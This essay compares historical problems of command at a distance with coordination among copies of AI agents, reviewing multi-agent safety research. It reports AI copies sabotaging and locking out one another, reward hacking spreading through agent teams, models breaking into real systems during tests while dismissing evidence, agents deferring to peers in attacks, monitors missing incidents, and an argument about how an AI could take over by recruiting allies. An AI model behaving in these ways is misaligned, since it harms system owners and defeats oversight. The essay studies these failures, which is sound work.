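People who apply the economics of the principal-agent problem to AI disagree about whether its results are reassuring. The optimists point out that the standard models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and that the principal in them pays an agency rent rather than losing everything. This rent is the extra that an agent can extract because he knows something the principal doesn't, such as how hard he is working. On this view, a cleverer agent extracts a larger rent only if he has more private information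 of this kind, so even a principal much less clever than his agents has no reason to prefer stupid ones.

The pessimists answer that the models usually assume a perfectly rational principal too. Such a principal would never hire an agent who was likely to leave him worse off than hiring nobody, so the models rule out the disaster that worries people. A real king who can't follow his adviser's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks his adviser's information. Competition may also force him to rely increasingly on the adviser, because rival kings have clever advisers as well. Many of the models also assume that courts will enforce a contract, but a powerful enough agent may be able to ignore them.

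I find the pessimists' point about unequal minds convincing for humans supervising AI, but it hardly applies among copies, which are all equally clever.

The remaining difficulty within a system of copies is private information, since each copy still sees things that the lead agent does not. Copies that serve one another faithfully could also still serve their owners badly. Patel expects the principal-agent problem to be worse outside the firm, between AI managers who know everything about the business and shareholders who know almost nothing.

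### One mind with different information

If copies of one AI had the same aims, that would remove at most one of the four causes of failure, commanders pursuing their own aims. Delay, overload and unclear orders would remain.

Identical training might not even remove that one cause. An instruction such as "protect yourself" gives each copy something different to protect, and "finish your task" gives each a different task. A thousand copies that each had the goal of staying in operation could compete for the same computers. Their goals coincide only if they are all pursuing the same outcome in the world. Howe and Burgoyne both wanted Britain to win, but each also wanted his own campaign to succeed.

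Copies that want the same outcome can still read an order differently. Suppose Medina Sidonia and Parma had been copies of one mind, with the same order to "join hands". The copy at sea expects the army to come out because it knows that the Flemish coast has no harbour for its ships, while the copy in Flanders expects the fleet to come in because it knows that its boats can't survive a fight. Each could ask what it would do in the other's place, but it could not answer correctly without knowing what the other knows.

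Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this problem. Groups of four agents, all running the same model, discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Over 400 trials for each model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups make the same mistake, and the result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models may largely overcome it.

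Many teams fail because nobody checks an assumption. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted descriptions of failures in agent teams into sixteen themes. In 109 cases, agents working on a cube puzzle made a move without confirming the layout with their partners. In another 64, agents stated wrong counts without confirming them. These totals are rough, because the four experts who checked the categories often disagreed about whether an agent had established the facts before acting.

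Cemri and Pan (2025) looked at failures more broadly, using 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems. The systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Cemri and Pan identified fourteen kinds of failure and used a language model to label the records:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not knowing when to stop |
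| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent |
| Checking the result | 24% | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all |

None of the fourteen kinds of failure involves an agent pursuing a career or serving a rival patron. The agents had no such motives, but they still failed often. Cemri and Pan blame both the models and the way people organised the systems. The models they tested are now old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, but a better model would not necessarily fix the problems caused by dividing a task badly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares these failures with those of agents that each hold private information and serve different principals. It finds that some failures, such as departing from the assigned task, are more severe among such agents.

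A copy's recent experience can also change how it interprets evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. One model saw strong signs that the systems were real and kept explaining them away. When Anthropic showed the same signs, one at a time, to copies of that model that had not been through the earlier work, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

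These copies had the same training, so the difference came from what the first one had been doing. Its briefing and its unfinished task both gave it reasons to keep believing in the simulation. Germain similarly held on to his belief in a loyal American majority, although loyalist exiles were encouraging him.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Although different information can set copies at odds, copies with similar information behave too much alike. When Anthropic asked 30 copies to build a game together, 18 of them independently gave their first piece of work the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all began sending requests many times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

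This similarity can help when a plan needs every agent to succeed, but it can hurt when the agents vote on a decision. Suppose five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. If the plan needs all five to succeed and their mistakes are independent, it works 59 per cent of the time. If they are perfect copies in the same situation, so that all succeed or all fail, it works 90 per cent of the time. But if the five are voting, a majority of independent voters will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas perfect copies will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Copies would therefore be better suited to leading three armies that all have to reach Montreal than to serving on a council meant to catch the king's errors.

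Copies also share the faults of the original. A copy of Philip II in Brussels would have understood Philip's wishes perfectly but would probably have put off the same decisions. Britain could replace Abercromby with Amherst after Ticonderoga because the two men were different. If every British general had been a copy of Abercromby, the next one might also have attacked without waiting for his artillery.

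### Copies at war with each other

Anthropic also tested copies with conflicting orders. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. Some disguised their own programs or locked the others out of the system.

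Anthropic ran this four-hour experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, often after one copy had locked the others out. In the successful runs, the copies worked out that they had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide.

The orders caused the conflict, as they did in 1777 when Germain approved two incompatible campaigns. Howe and Burgoyne at least knew of each other's plans and never sabotaged each other, though Howe's order to Clinton in October came close to sabotage. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that a capable model can recover from such a mistake, but that it needs someone with the authority to choose between the orders.

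### How misconduct spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that copies can also lead one another into reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automatic check. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, although most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct answer could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told an agent that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' work. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments:

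| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record shows only honest work | 4% |
| The record shows a cheat that the automatic check accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit later reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| The record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate warns against an accepted cheat | 82% |
| A teammate gives the same warning about a cheat with no label | 20% |

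The agents had the same training and the same rule throughout, so the change came from what they saw. Some wrote that the acceptance showed the cheat was allowed. They may also have copied the cheat because it gave them a working method, which would explain why many still cheated after the reviewer had rejected it.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

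These results complicate Patel's hope that copies will pass on everything they learn. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. The notes passed on little of the bad habit, but they may also have lost other things the first agent had learned. A method that passed on a copy's experience in full might pass on the habit too.

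Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates could be quite different in other work.

Training an agent to cooperate may make it easier for a group to lead it astray. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a group of OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during testing. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents contributed to this deference. He argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe alone, and recommends monitoring agents with a different model from the one they run on.

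All these agents worked for people, not for an AI with plans of its own, so their failures are only indirect evidence about an AI centre. Such a centre might train its copies more carefully for its own purposes, or the copies might drift from its aims in the same ways.

### Would a right to suspend orders help?

A lead agent could give its subagents the Spanish official's right to suspend a harmful order and report back. They might wait a few seconds for an answer instead of a year or two. But the lead agent would have to read every objection, so the subagents would need a rule about when to object. The Spanish test of irreparable damage might work quite well. A subagent could carry out most doubtful orders but stop and ask before doing anything it could not undo.

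Developers' published rules for their models already allow a kind of objection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets the model voice disagreement or decline a task as a conscientious objector would, but not resist through deception or sabotage. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should refuse openly rather than quietly do a worse job. Like the Spanish formula, these rules separate refusing an order from rejecting the authority behind it. But they concern orders from people, and an AI centre could give its own subagents different rules.

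An agent that has the right to stop and explain also has to use it. All of Vaid's agents had this right, but most of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted copied it instead. But having no way to stop can do harm too. In one incident Anthropic assessed, a model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Someone must also be able to act on the objection. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs under instructions not to cheat. One found a way to make the automatic checker accept false proofs, and the platform put every accepted proof into a shared library where the other agents could find it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 14 per cent of the agents cheated. The group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24 per cent of the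 agents warned their peers, filed complaints or refused to take part. They had no tools for stopping the others, whereas a Spanish official who objected to an order could at least hold it back while the Council decided.

The timing of an objection also matters. In Vaid's experiments, a warning worked well against an unlabelled cheat but poorly against one the system had already accepted. A lead agent would therefore do better to hear objections before it approves work and shares it with other copies.

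Finally, the lead agent might judge an objection badly if it shares the subagent's blind spots. Anthropic found that one type of monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious of the company's incidents, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. The Spanish crown had other officials report on its viceroys, and copies of an AI might likewise need to be checked by a different model or by people.

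### Limits of the analogy

In some ways, command would be easier for an AI than it was in the historical cases. Germain could not find out in advance how Howe would read a letter. An AI centre could test a draft order on a thousand copies, each given different local information, and rewrite the order if they disagreed. It could also replace a bad agent in seconds, whereas Philip spent most of a year persuading Requesens to go to Brussels.

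An AI centre could also inspect its agents much more closely. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for incidents like the four it had found. No king could have read everything his viceroys wrote and said. But Anthropic's earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, so having the records did not guarantee that anyone would notice the problem.

In other ways, the historical cases make command look easier than it would be with AI copies. The threat of a later inspection gave Spanish officials a reason to obey even when nobody was watching, but a copy with no career has no such reason. In its report on multi-agent systems, Anthropic observes that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A centre that relied on copies would lose one of the crown's main means of control and depend more on having trained them well.

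A campaign can also succeed when the centre has little control over it. In 1519 Hernán Cortés sailed for Mexico although Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had tried to take the command away from him. Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest him the next year. Cortés defeated it, recruited most of its men and went on to conquer the Aztec Empire. In 1527 Francisco Pizarro refused an order from the governor of Panama to come home, and stayed on an island off the Pacific coast with about a dozen men. He later reached Peru, then returned with the crown's permission to conquer it.

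In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that an AI would not need godlike technology or great resources to take over. He describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle. By one estimate, in a comment published with the talk, 98 per cent of Cortés's army were local allies. Cortés could make such alliances because he was in Mexico, and Velázquez could not have arranged them by letter from Cuba.

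Kokotajlo's examples are all successes, and he mentions that other expeditions probably wandered around the Americas and starved. Holding a large empire was also harder than winning it, partly because of distance. But Cortés's disobedience of his governor, Velázquez, made little difference to the people of Mexico. An AI whose agents often misunderstood or ignored it could still be very dangerous to everyone else. However, it might not get what it wanted from the conquest, just as Velázquez got nothing when Charles V made Cortés governor of New Spain in 1522.
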